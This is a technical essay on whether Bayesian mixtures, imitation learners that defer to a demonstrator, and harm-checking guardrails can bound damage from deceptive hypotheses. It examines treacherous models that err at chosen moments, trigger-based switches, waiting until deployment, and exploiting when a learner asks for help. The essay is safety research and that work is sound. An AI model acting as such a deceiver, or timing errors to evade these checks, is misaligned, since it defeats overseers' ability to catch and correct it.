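A deceptive hypothesis predicts exactly as well as the true one until it errs, so a good track record cannot distinguish the two. Before that error, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factors, and their ratio stays at its prior value. A Bayesian mixture still limits the total error that deceptive hypotheses can cause.

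### The dominance inequality

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis h* (it no longer stands for regression coefficients), and let M(c) again be the mixture's probability for a whole sequence c. The guarantee comes from the same inequality that limited the regret of a perfectly trained network:

M(c) = Σ P(h) × P(c | h) ≥ w × P(c | h*)

−ln M(c) ≤ −ln P(c | h*) + ln(1/w)

total log loss of the mixture − total log loss of h* ≤ ln(1/w)

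Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, calls the property in the first line dominance.

The limit on total excess loss applies to every sequence, whatever its length or source. It depends only on w, so for a given w it is the same whether there is one deceptive hypothesis or a million.

If h* generates the data, the mixture's probabilities also approach the true ones. The expected sum of the squared differences between them, over all steps, is at most ln(1/w). Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, credit this theorem to Ray Solomonoff. So the mixture's probability for a symbol differs from the true one by more than ε at no more than ln(1/w)/ε² steps on average. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1,400 steps.

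The regression problems need a different bound because a normal prior gives every exact set of coefficients zero weight. For d unknown coefficients, Hutter's bound grows roughly as (d/2) × ln n, where n is the length of the sequence. With 20 coefficients, each doubling of the sequence length adds about 6.9 to the bound.

### Twenty errors or a million

Suppose every hypothesis makes definite yes-or-no predictions and the true one has prior weight w = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A weighted majority vote predicts the answer backed by more of the surviving weight, which is the total weight of the hypotheses not yet refuted. Each wrong prediction refutes hypotheses holding at least half of that weight. The surviving weight starts at 1 and can't fall below 2⁻²⁰, because the true hypothesis is never refuted, so the vote is wrong at most 20 times.

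No deterministic method can improve on this in general, as Hutter showed in the earlier *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. For example, with 2²⁰ hypotheses, one for each possible sequence of 20 yes-or-no answers, there is always one that predicts the opposite of the method every time. If that hypothesis is true, the method gets all 20 answers wrong.

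Hard selection, which follows a single heaviest hypothesis, can do far worse. Poland and Hutter give an example with N equally weighted hypotheses, in which the true sequence is "yes" forever. Each wrong hypothesis predicts "yes" until its own step and "no" from then on. The surviving hypotheses are always tied, so hard selection may pick the one that is about to fail. If it does so every time, it errs N − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times for N = 2²⁰. The weighted majority errs at most once, when only two hypotheses are left.

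The general bounds differ in the same way, with ln(1/w) for the mixture and a bound of order 1/w for the single best hypothesis. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) shows that the gap appears even for coin tosses. If the true coin is fair and the rival hypotheses have biases ever closer to one half, the total squared error from selecting the single best hypothesis can be of order 1/w. This matters less for coins, because the expected error at any one step is small and most of the total comes very late. With deceptive hypotheses, the error at each step need not stay small, because their predictions can change completely from one step to the next.

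### When the errors come and what they cost

The mixture guarantee limits the total excess loss, but not when it occurs. Suppose a deceptive hypothesis has 1,000 times the prior weight of the true one, and the two make the same predictions for a million steps. When the deceptive hypothesis first errs, the mixture gives the true answer a probability of only 1/1,001. Its log loss at that step is 6.9, well within the limit of 13.9 for w = 2⁻²⁰. The true answer then refutes the deceptive hypothesis, but the mixture has already erred, at a step determined by that hypothesis.

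The loss can also come late even when no single rival hypothesis dominates. In the example with N = 2²⁰ hypotheses, the mixture's loss over the first 524,288 steps is 0.69, and the last wrong hypothesis adds another 0.69 in a single step.

Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) points out that even a very low error rate allows an error at a very important time. Rare errors may do little harm if they occur at random, but they can do serious harm if an adversary chooses when they occur.

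The theorem also doesn't limit how much harm an error can do. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extends the guarantee from log loss to the losses that result from decisions, but it assumes that each loss lies between 0 and 1 and that decisions don't influence what happens next. With that cap, 20 errors add at most 20 to the total loss. Both assumptions fail if one error can destroy the system or its surroundings.

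In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so there is time to collect data and retrain before anything irreversible happens. A limit on total error is then nearly enough. In high-stakes situations, the system must be able to avoid acting on a prediction that might be wrong.

### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

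The imitation learner designed by Cohen and colleagues avoids this by deferring to its human demonstrator. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight, which it updates only on actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It forms a leading group. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
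3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model assigns.
4. It acts with these probabilities. They may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

If one leading model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. If a deceptive model gives one action a probability of 1 and the true model gives the other a probability of 1, the lower probability for each action is zero, so the learner always asks.

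While the true model is in the leading group, a deceptive model can make the learner ask the demonstrator what to do, but it can't make the learner likely to take an action that the demonstrator would be unlikely to take. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator would take some action, and θ the probability that the learner asks. The learner chooses that action itself with probability at most p, and asking the demonstrator adds θ × p, so the total is at most (1 + θ) × p. Since θ is at most 1, no action in a single step is more than twice as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. These factors multiply over many steps, so this argument gives a useful bound for a long sequence only if θ soon becomes small.

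The first theorem limits the asking. With A possible actions,

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The learner may go on asking forever, but less and less often.

Another theorem shows that the true model stays in the leading group at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. This is because data from the true model rarely lowers its posterior weight by a large factor. Each observation x multiplies the inverse of that weight by M(x)/P(x), where M(x) is the mixture's probability for x and P(x) is the true one. When x comes from the true model, this factor averages Σ P(x) × M(x)/P(x), which is at most 1. A positive quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in K chance of ever growing K-fold. If α is a hundredth of w, the true model therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping out of the group.

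Neither theorem assumes that the environment restarts after a mistake or that people behave the same way every day, but the bound on the number of queries is very large. Because α must be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. For w = 2⁻²⁰, α = w/100 and two actions, it is about 6 × 10³¹.

Cohen and colleagues note that their bound resembles the one for hard selection rather than the logarithmic one for mixtures. A hypothesis with little weight has little influence on a mixture, but any single member of the leading group can block a prediction, so each deceptive model that gets into the group can trigger a separate question.

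The learner may ask far fewer questions than the bound allows. In a toy example, it imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with 3¹² = 531,441 models of her to consider. Over 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, it asked her an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation in only three-eighths of the steps, and the learner asked in about 4% of those. If all models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the number of questions in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. None of the models was built to deceive, so the example shows that the learner can resolve ordinary uncertainty with few questions, but it doesn't test the worst case.

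Cohen and colleagues also proved that events the demonstrator would rarely cause remain unlikely under the learner. The theorem requires the environment to react the same way to an action whether the demonstrator or the learner chose it. Its bound is so loose that, with the numbers used above for the limit on asking, it constrains only events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below roughly e^(−39 billion).

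All these results assume that the demonstrator's exact behaviour is among the countably many models considered (realizability). The safety theorems also require α to be well below w, although nobody knows w in advance.

### How many questions are necessary

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano argued that a heavy dependence on w may be unavoidable. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses about a perfectly predictable human, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one of these decisions, unknown in advance, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with the rest.

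Every decision then looks the same to the learner, because one hypothesis always disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but once it is the true one, and a weighted majority vote would make its only error there. A learner that must avoid this error has to ask a question at every decision, so the number of questions grows as 1/w. Christiano thought the prior weight of a correct model of a person was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

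Michael Cohen agreed with the conclusion but thought the case unrealistic. Most hypotheses about a person get ordinary things wrong, so each early question would eliminate a large share of the weight. A slow phase would begin only after this logarithmic one, when the remaining rivals are all good enough to be deceptive. The length of the slow phase would depend on how much weight these rivals have compared with the truth, not on w itself.

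Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm with a bound of this kind. It uses two numbers:

- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with less weight than this.
- ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses, the ones that would cause harm.

For a yes-or-no decision, let p₁ and p₀ be the total prior weights of the unrefuted hypotheses that predict "yes" and "no". The algorithm answers "yes" if p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than ε, or if no unrefuted hypothesis predicts "no". It answers "no" in the reverse cases and asks the human otherwise. Malign hypotheses hold at most ε of the weight, so an answer that leads by more than ε would still lead without them.

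While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, and each question removes about half the weight. This takes about log(1/ε) questions. Once the surviving weight is down to around ε, each further question removes at least one hypothesis with weight δ or more, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total is of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With δ = 2⁻²⁰ and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, that is roughly a thousand questions, compared with a million for a method that needs 1/δ.

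Besides realizability, Kosoy assumed deterministic hypotheses, known values of ε and δ, and that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe. Christiano accepted the result for predictable humans. When humans are unpredictable, a malign hypothesis can shift probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error, and he expected the overhead in that case to be of order (ε/δ)², or about a million again in the example.

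The remaining disagreement was about the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He assumed a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length. If a good model takes a trillion bits, he argued, it would not be surprising for the intended model to be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one, and that alone gives a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰.

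Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model would be longer than a truthful one, because it has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. The part that works out the truth should therefore be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that part of a program can be longer than the program itself, since a short program may generate a long one and run it. He added that if Cohen were right, no special algorithm would be needed, because one could use the simplest model that fits. Cohen accepted this and said he worked on the problem in case his view was wrong.

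That exchange weakens the case for the bound. If malign hypotheses have little weight, the bound guarantees few questions, but the danger was already smaller. If they have a lot of weight, the number of questions is astronomical. The algorithm helps most when their weight is between these extremes, and no theorem establishes whether it is. Demski likewise thinks the central problem is that there is no proof that malign hypotheses are more complex than benign ones.

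They also disagreed about whether deceptive hypotheses would spread out their errors. Cohen argued that many would err at the same important moments, when a single question could expose them all, because none gains from using up the human's patience for the others. Christiano countered that a deceiver gains nothing by erring when the learner is certain to ask, so competent deceivers would avoid choosing the same moments.

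Asking for advice can be dangerous. Any leading hypothesis can break the agreement, so a malign one has some control over when the system stops and waits. Demski, who considers this the most serious objection to the approach, gives the example of a self-driving car that asks for advice when it needs to swerve. Kosoy had assumed that asking is always safe, though she said this assumption should be questioned. Christiano raised the related worry that many safe systems might all stop at the same moment.

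### The most cautious plausible theory

A similar method can limit harm without a demonstrator on call. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes. The hypotheses are theories of the world, and each gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if its estimate of that probability exceeds a threshold.

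The mixture's estimate of the probability of harm can be too low. Suppose the probability is 0.1% under a theory with posterior weight 0.99 and 90% under another with weight 0.01. The weighted average is about 1%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action, even though the second theory may be true. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate from any theory in the leading group, which is defined as in the imitation learner. If α is 0.01 or less, the group includes the second theory, and the guardrail blocks the action.

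They prove that if α is less than q × w, then with probability at least 1 − q the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the group, at any time and for any action. The proof again uses the fact that the true theory's posterior weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. If all observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works, which is to use the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. With enough data, that theory's estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed, and its assumption excludes a deceptive hypothesis whose predictions change at an opportune moment.

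The group rule can also cover tampering with the records of harm. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the system records harm. The two agree as long as the recording works, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay in the leading group until the recording first fails. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the records would favour the wrong theory.

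Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent that chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The rewards depend on ten unknown bits, which gives 1,024 theories, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward, while values close to 1 blocked little and led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the mixture's average.

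Here w is about 1/1,000, so 95% confidence in the theorem's bound requires an α below about 1/20,000. An agent with this guarantee can therefore probably do very little, and Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. Even perfect knowledge of each action's risk doesn't make a long episode safe. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%.

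### If the true hypothesis is missing

The dominance inequality holds for any hypothesis h* in the mixture, true or not, so the mixture's total log loss is never much higher than that of the best hypothesis. Without realizability, however, the inequality doesn't protect against deception, because the best hypothesis so far may be a deceptive one.

Suppose the mixture lacks the true hypothesis, and a deceptive hypothesis has a log loss 0.005 lower per step than the best honest one. After 10,000 steps its total loss is 50 lower, so its weight relative to the honest hypothesis has grown by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. With any ordinary α, the honest hypothesis will have dropped out of the leading group well before then. When the deceptive hypothesis errs, the group may contain no hypothesis that predicts differently, in which case the imitation learner doesn't ask and the guardrail doesn't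 block the action. If the mixture had included the truth, we could not have expected any rival to build up such a lead over it.

Cohen argued in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that it is reasonable to assume realizability for imitation, because the learner can be larger than the person it models. Demski disagreed, arguing that even if only 100 neurons mattered and each had ten possible settings, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ candidate models, and any model short of an exact copy would sometimes, by chance, predict worse than a competing model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match is often unrealistic. They suggest that a close approximation in the model class might be enough if bad events are also unlikely under it, but they have not proved this.

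## Which account would let the guarantee apply

The mixture guarantee protects against deceptive hypotheses only under four conditions:

1. The weight of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probabilities it gave to all the outcomes so far.
2. An honest hypothesis that predicts correctly has positive prior weight.
3. The predictor sees the true outcome after each prediction.
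4. The deceptive hypothesis is one component of the mixture, and not the network that computes the mixture.

The three accounts differ mainly on the first condition. The other three conditions depend on the training data, how people use the network, and the kind of network that training has produced.

The bound on total log loss requires only the weak reading of the Bayesian account, because a network whose predictions equal the mixture's on every prompt has the same loss whether or not it represents any hypotheses internally. But the imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues and the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues compare the leading hypotheses with one another, and the mixture's average doesn't show whether those hypotheses disagree. A mixture probability of 0.5 could mean that every hypothesis gives 0.5, or that half the weight is on hypotheses that give 1 and half on hypotheses that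 give 0. The imitation learner should ask for help only in the second case. To build either system from a trained network, researchers would need the strong reading to be true and a way to read the hypotheses and their weights from the activations.

### Averaging and selection

Exact averaging meets the first condition by definition, and its guarantee also tolerates some miscalibration. Suppose the weight of h is proportional to P(h) × exp(−η × total loss of h), which is Bayes' rule when η = 1 and the loss is log loss. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the standard result that, whatever the data,

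total loss of the mixture − total loss of h ≤ (1/η) × ln(1/P(h))

For log loss, this holds whenever 0 < η ≤ 1. A network that updates half as strongly as Bayes' rule therefore has twice the usual limit, or 27.7 instead of 13.9 for a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰. Above η = 1 the proof fails, and a very large η amounts to hard selection, where the only available bound is of order 1/w. Consistent underconfidence weakens the guarantee much less than extreme overconfidence does.

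Even that weaker bound applies only if the network selects by posterior weight. The validation method of Bai and colleagues scores each procedure only on the held-out examples, so errors elsewhere in the prompt don't affect its score. The selective induction head uses every transition but averages the scores.

A transformer can be designed to meet the first condition. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that runs a weighted majority vote. In each round it receives yes-or-no predictions from n experts, makes its own prediction and then receives the true outcome. A single vector carries the logarithm of every expert's weight between rounds. Attention's softmax turns the logarithms back into weights, and the update adds η to the logarithm for each expert that was right. Adding to a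 logarithm multiplies the weight, so the evidence accumulates as the guarantee requires.

The exact version needs infinitely sharp attention in some places. Anand and colleagues proved that, with finite sharpness, the error can be made as small as desired on every possible history up to a fixed length, which is much stronger than a bound on the average error. But the experts' predictions come from outside the network, and the vector grows in proportion to the number of experts, so 2²⁰ hypotheses would need about a million dimensions. Anand and colleagues also trained a small transformer with the same kind of memory. It predicted better than comparable models that stored their state as ordinary tokens, but the proof covers only the constructed network.

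### Regret bounds for optimizers

If a network instead runs gradient descent on a small linear model, it keeps no weights on hypotheses. Optimizers have guarantees of their own, called regret bounds, which compare their total loss with that of the best coefficient vector. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, studied learners that predict w·x, see the true y and update w after each example. If some vector u predicts every y exactly, gradient descent with a suitable step size satisfies

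total squared error ≤ ‖u‖² × X²

where X is the length of the longest input. Like the mixture guarantee, this holds for every sequence, and it doesn't depend on how many other vectors fitted the earlier data. The squared length of u takes the place of ln(1/w).

No small model that researchers have identified inside a language model has a coefficient vector for "an honest person wrote this text". A bound against the best vector therefore does not guarantee honesty. If the best vector describes deceptive behaviour, an optimizer can satisfy its bound by imitating that behaviour.

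An optimizer can have a guarantee for named hypotheses if their predictions are its inputs. Suppose each of N hypotheses predicts +1 or −1 at every step and one of them is always right. The best vector then has a 1 for that hypothesis and 0 for the rest, so ‖u‖² = 1 and X² = N. Kivinen and Warmuth compared gradient descent with exponentiated gradient, a form of mirror descent. The version that allows negative coefficients has a bound of 2 ln(2N) in this case:

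| Number of hypotheses | Gradient descent | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.2 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 1,048,576 | 29.1 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 56.8 |

Predicting +1 when the answer is −1 adds 4 to the loss, so with a million hypotheses exponentiated gradient can make at most seven such errors. Gradient descent does worse because all the inputs have the same size. It changes all N coefficients by equal amounts after each error, so the correct hypothesis's coefficient grows little relative to the others.

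This difference appears in experiments as well as in the bounds. In Kivinen and Warmuth's experiments, gradient descent needed roughly as many examples as there were inputs, even when almost all the inputs were irrelevant. Doubling the number of irrelevant inputs added only a constant to the loss of exponentiated gradient. The advantage reverses when every input matters equally. If all N coefficients are 1 and only one input is active at a time, the bound for gradient descent is N, while the bound for exponentiated gradient grows as N² ln(2N).

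An optimizer could therefore provide a logarithmic guarantee if it updated weights on hypotheses multiplicatively. The constructions of von Oswald and colleagues instead update coefficients additively. They also take a fixed number of steps on the whole prompt, whereas these regret bounds assume an update after every example.

Gradient descent can itself be described as a kind of mixture. van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, showed that its estimate is the mean of an exponentially weighted distribution over coefficient vectors, with a normal prior. But the weights depend on a straight-line approximation to each loss, so they aren't products of likelihoods. With a prior variance of 1 and a constant step size, the bound is

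excess loss ≤ ‖u − w₁‖² / 2η + (η/2) × Σ ‖gₜ‖²

where w₁ is the starting vector and gₜ is the gradient at step t. The first term depends on the distance from the start to u, and the second can grow with every step. If that distance and all the gradients have length at most 1, the best constant η gives a limit of √T after T steps. That is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, while the limit for an exact mixture stays at 13.9 for w = 2⁻²⁰.

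Log loss causes a further problem, even for multiplicative updates. The gradient of the mixture's log loss involves the ratio P(y | h) / M(y), where M(y) is the mixture's probability for the outcome. Suppose an honest hypothesis with weight 0.001 is certain of the true outcome, and the rest of the weight is on a hypothesis that rules it out. The ratio for the honest hypothesis is 1,000. With a step size of only 0.01, exponentiated gradient raises its weight from 0.1% to 96% in one step. That helps when the honest hypothesis is right, but it also means a bad hypothesis can regain its weight after one lucky prediction.

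Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, proved that this instability can cause large losses. For two hypotheses and any step size, there is a sequence on which exponentiated gradient's excess loss over the best fixed blend grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. In their example, one hypothesis is wrong throughout the first half, and then the two alternate in being right. A large step size makes the weights swing too far, and a small one prevents the method from learning. Ordinary gradient descent can even reduce a weight to exactly zero and incur an infinite loss. The mirror descent step that D'Angelo and Flammarion found in transformers uses the same kind of gradient, so its resemblance to Bayesian updating does not give it the mixture guarantee.

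Orseau and colleagues propose a more stable update:

new weight of h = old weight of h × (1 − η + η × P(y | h) / M(y))

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With a smaller η, a hypothesis keeps at least a fraction 1 − η of its weight at each update, no matter how wrong its prediction is, but the mixture's total excess loss over any single hypothesis is at most ln(1/w)/η. In the example with weights of 0.001 and 0.999, suppose the heavier hypothesis is wrong at every later step. With η = 0.01, it still has 98.9% of the weight after its first error, and the mixture's total excess loss is about 167, compared with 6.9 under Bayes' rule.

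### Two calculations for near-mixtures

Averaging the evidence and forgetting it both violate the first condition, and neither leaves a useful limit on total loss. In the two calculations that follow, an honest and a deceptive hypothesis start with equal weights and make identical predictions until the deceptive one gives the true outcome a probability of 0.002 and the honest one gives it 0.9. Bayes' rule then lowers the deceptive hypothesis's weight relative to the honest one's by a factor of 450, so its share falls from 50% to 0.2%.

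The first calculation uses the selective induction head's weights, which are proportional to exp(β × average score). Here β = 10, and the error comes at the last of 1,000 steps. Both hypotheses score 0.5 while they agree, but at the error the deceptive one scores 0.002 and the other 0.998. Their average scores differ by only about 0.001, so the deceptive hypothesis's relative weight is multiplied by e^(−0.01), a drop of about 1% that leaves it with 49.8% of the total weight.

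If the hypothesis competing with the honest one keeps erring at every step, its share falls to 1% only after roughly 860 errors. By then the predictor's total log loss exceeds the honest hypothesis's by more than 100, whereas the loss of an exact mixture of the two hypotheses could never exceed it by more than 0.69.

A larger β speeds up the response, and D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained heads learn large values. With β = 10,000, one flagrant error in 1,000 steps would reduce the relative weight by a factor of about 20,000. But a chance difference of 0.001 in the average scores would have the same effect.

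*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a milder departure of this kind. Its model of how language models update their beliefs assumes that the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew as the square root of that number, for instance, the thousandth example would add only 1.6% as much as the first. A deceptive hypothesis would then lose less weight for an error late in a long context than for an early one.

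The second calculation uses exponential forgetting. In the filter that Zhang, Yang and Wang fitted to language models, each weight is raised to the power γ before every update. An error that changed the relative weights by a factor of 450 therefore counts as a factor of 450^(γᵏ) after k more steps. The table uses γ = 0.88, the value that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and assumes that the hypotheses agree again after the error:

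| Steps since the error | Honest weight divided by deceptive weight | Deceptive hypothesis's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 15% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 38% |
| 40 | 1.04 | 49% |

After 40 steps, the deceptive hypothesis can err again at almost no disadvantage. Each such error adds about 0.67 to the predictor's excess log loss. With one error every 40 steps, the total reaches about 67 after 4,000 steps and keeps rising without limit.

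The filter also erases the effect of the prior. If the honest hypothesis started with a million times the weight of a deceptive one, and the two kept agreeing, it would have only 1.09 times the weight within 40 steps. A thousand deceptive hypotheses that agreed with it would then together hold nearly all the weight, however little they started with.

A predictor can adapt to a changing source and keep the guarantee by treating each possible pattern of changes as a hypothesis with its own prior weight and applying Bayes' rule to these hypotheses. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* uses this approach to derive bounds for more complex strategies from the bound for exponential weights.

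### Conditions that no account guarantees

A network can closely match an exact mixture on average and still make large errors on rare prompts, where a deceptive hypothesis is most dangerous. If the average distance in Zhang and colleagues' theorem were 0.001, the network could still be completely wrong on one prompt in 10,000. The theorem also assumes that every concept gives every possible token at least some fixed minimum probability, which excludes hypotheses that rule out the true outcome.

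Small errors also add up. Feder and Urbanke's best transformers came within 0.01 bits per token of the exact predictor. Over 100,000 tokens, an average gap of that size would add 1,000 bits to the total loss, while the mixture guarantee for w = 2⁻²⁰ limits the extra loss to 20 bits. The guarantee would transfer almost unchanged only if the gap shrank quickly as the context grew, or if researchers could bound the total error on every prompt, as Anand and colleagues did for their constructed network.

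The third condition, that the network sees the true outcome after each prediction, fails when a network treats its own output as evidence. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

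Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random, say box 1. If it then updates on this choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the real probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If θ is the location of the prize, a the action and o what the model sees afterwards, the wrong and right updates are

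wrong: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

right: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The "do" marks the action as the model's own intervention. The right update leaves out P(a | θ), because the model chose the action without knowing θ. The action's consequences still count as evidence, so finding a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

A language model adds each word it writes to its context. Suppose an honest and a deceptive hypothesis have equal weight, and the honest one gives a certain word a probability of 0.1 while the deceptive one gives it 0.9. If the model writes that word and treats it as evidence, the deceptive hypothesis's weight rises to 0.9, although the model has learned nothing about the world. Several such words could almost eliminate the honest hypothesis before any outside feedback arrived. The learner designed by Cohen and colleagues avoids this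 by updating only on the demonstrator's actions.

Ortega and colleagues propose training models with different error signals for their own actions and for outside observations, so that the models treat the two differently. This requires knowing which parts of the data are actions and what information the expert had. The problem is smaller when the context reveals everything the expert knew, because the model's own choice then carries no extra information about that knowledge.

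Weights fixed in training, like those in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, cannot fall during a prompt. If a deceptive strategy had a fixed weight of 10% and assigned a probability of 100% to a harmful prediction, the network would give that prediction a probability of at least 10%, however often the strategy had failed earlier in the prompt.

The fourth condition is the hardest to check. A network could compute an exact mixture on ordinary prompts but switch to a different computation when it recognized a trigger. The guarantee would not limit the damage, because the switch would be part of the network, not a hypothesis whose probability Bayes' rule could lower. In-context learning would not remove the switch either, because it does not change the network's weights.

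The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* shows how easy it is to confuse the two levels. One commenter objected that the proof assumed training would produce a perfectly Bayesian model, when the real problem is that nobody knows what kind of model it will produce. Another explained that Bayesian updating in the proof represents the training process, and the hypotheses represent the models it might select. A deceptive network is then one hypothesis among many, and the others can expose it. The first commenter accepted this, but still thought that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. With in-context learning, any mixture is instead inside a single network that training has already selected.

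### Whether efficient learners approximate Bayes

Christiano and Kosoy disagreed in the same discussion about whether a Bayesian guarantee could apply to practical learners. Christiano likened the search for a neural network to hard selection, and expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. A safe system would then have to run many extra hypotheses to check for disagreement. He estimated that this could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ, the ratio from Kosoy's bound on the number of questions.

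Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm cannot run every hypothesis but can probably consider several plausible ones. A deceptive hypothesis must do this itself, because it has to track both its own situation and the world it is trying to mislead. If it can do this efficiently, a learning algorithm should be able to as well.

Christiano answered that nobody knows how to write such an algorithm, and that the deceiver has an easier task because it can reason about a short list of possibilities, while the learner has to search a space broad enough to include the truth. Kosoy thought the learner needed only to avoid missing the true hypothesis. She suggested that a learner that finds one hypothesis should also find any others that this hypothesis has worked out, but she had no proof. One of her practical ideas was to train a second model to make the opposite prediction and compare how easily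 the two models learn. She said she was nowhere near a solution.

Kosoy also expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it would need few samples relative to some rich prior. This is plausible but not enough for the guarantee, because an algorithm can learn quickly from typical data and still act on a single hypothesis that makes a well-timed error. Training several networks might not help, since networks produced by the same process tend to behave alike and could all make the same error.

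Later experiments support Kosoy's point that one forward pass can take account of more than one hypothesis. The transformers in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* gave almost exact posterior weights to two classes of function while both were still plausible. But the classes were simple, and neither contained a hypothesis designed to err at a chosen moment. Christiano's comparison fits training better than in-context learning, because ordinary training produces one network without posterior weights for the alternatives.

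Kosoy proposed using this difference. Developers could train a network on artificial environments drawn from a broad prior, reward it for accurate predictions and let it abstain when uncertain. They could then compare its performance with the theoretical best. If the real world were another draw from the same prior, the network could not distinguish deployment from training. Testing it in n environments, each for as long as the planned deployment, could reduce the probability of failure to the order of 1/n.

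The main objection is that a competitive system will probably also need real text, which could reveal whether deployment has begun. A deceptive network might wait, for example, until somebody factored a number that its developers could not factor during training. Kosoy replied that the real world would then not be a draw from the training prior, so the realizability assumption would fail, and the Bayesian guarantee requires that assumption too. This is a fair reply about the assumption, but the two guarantees still differ when it holds. The exact mixture has a limit on every sequence, while testing in n environments can easily miss a failure that occurs in far fewer than one environment in n.
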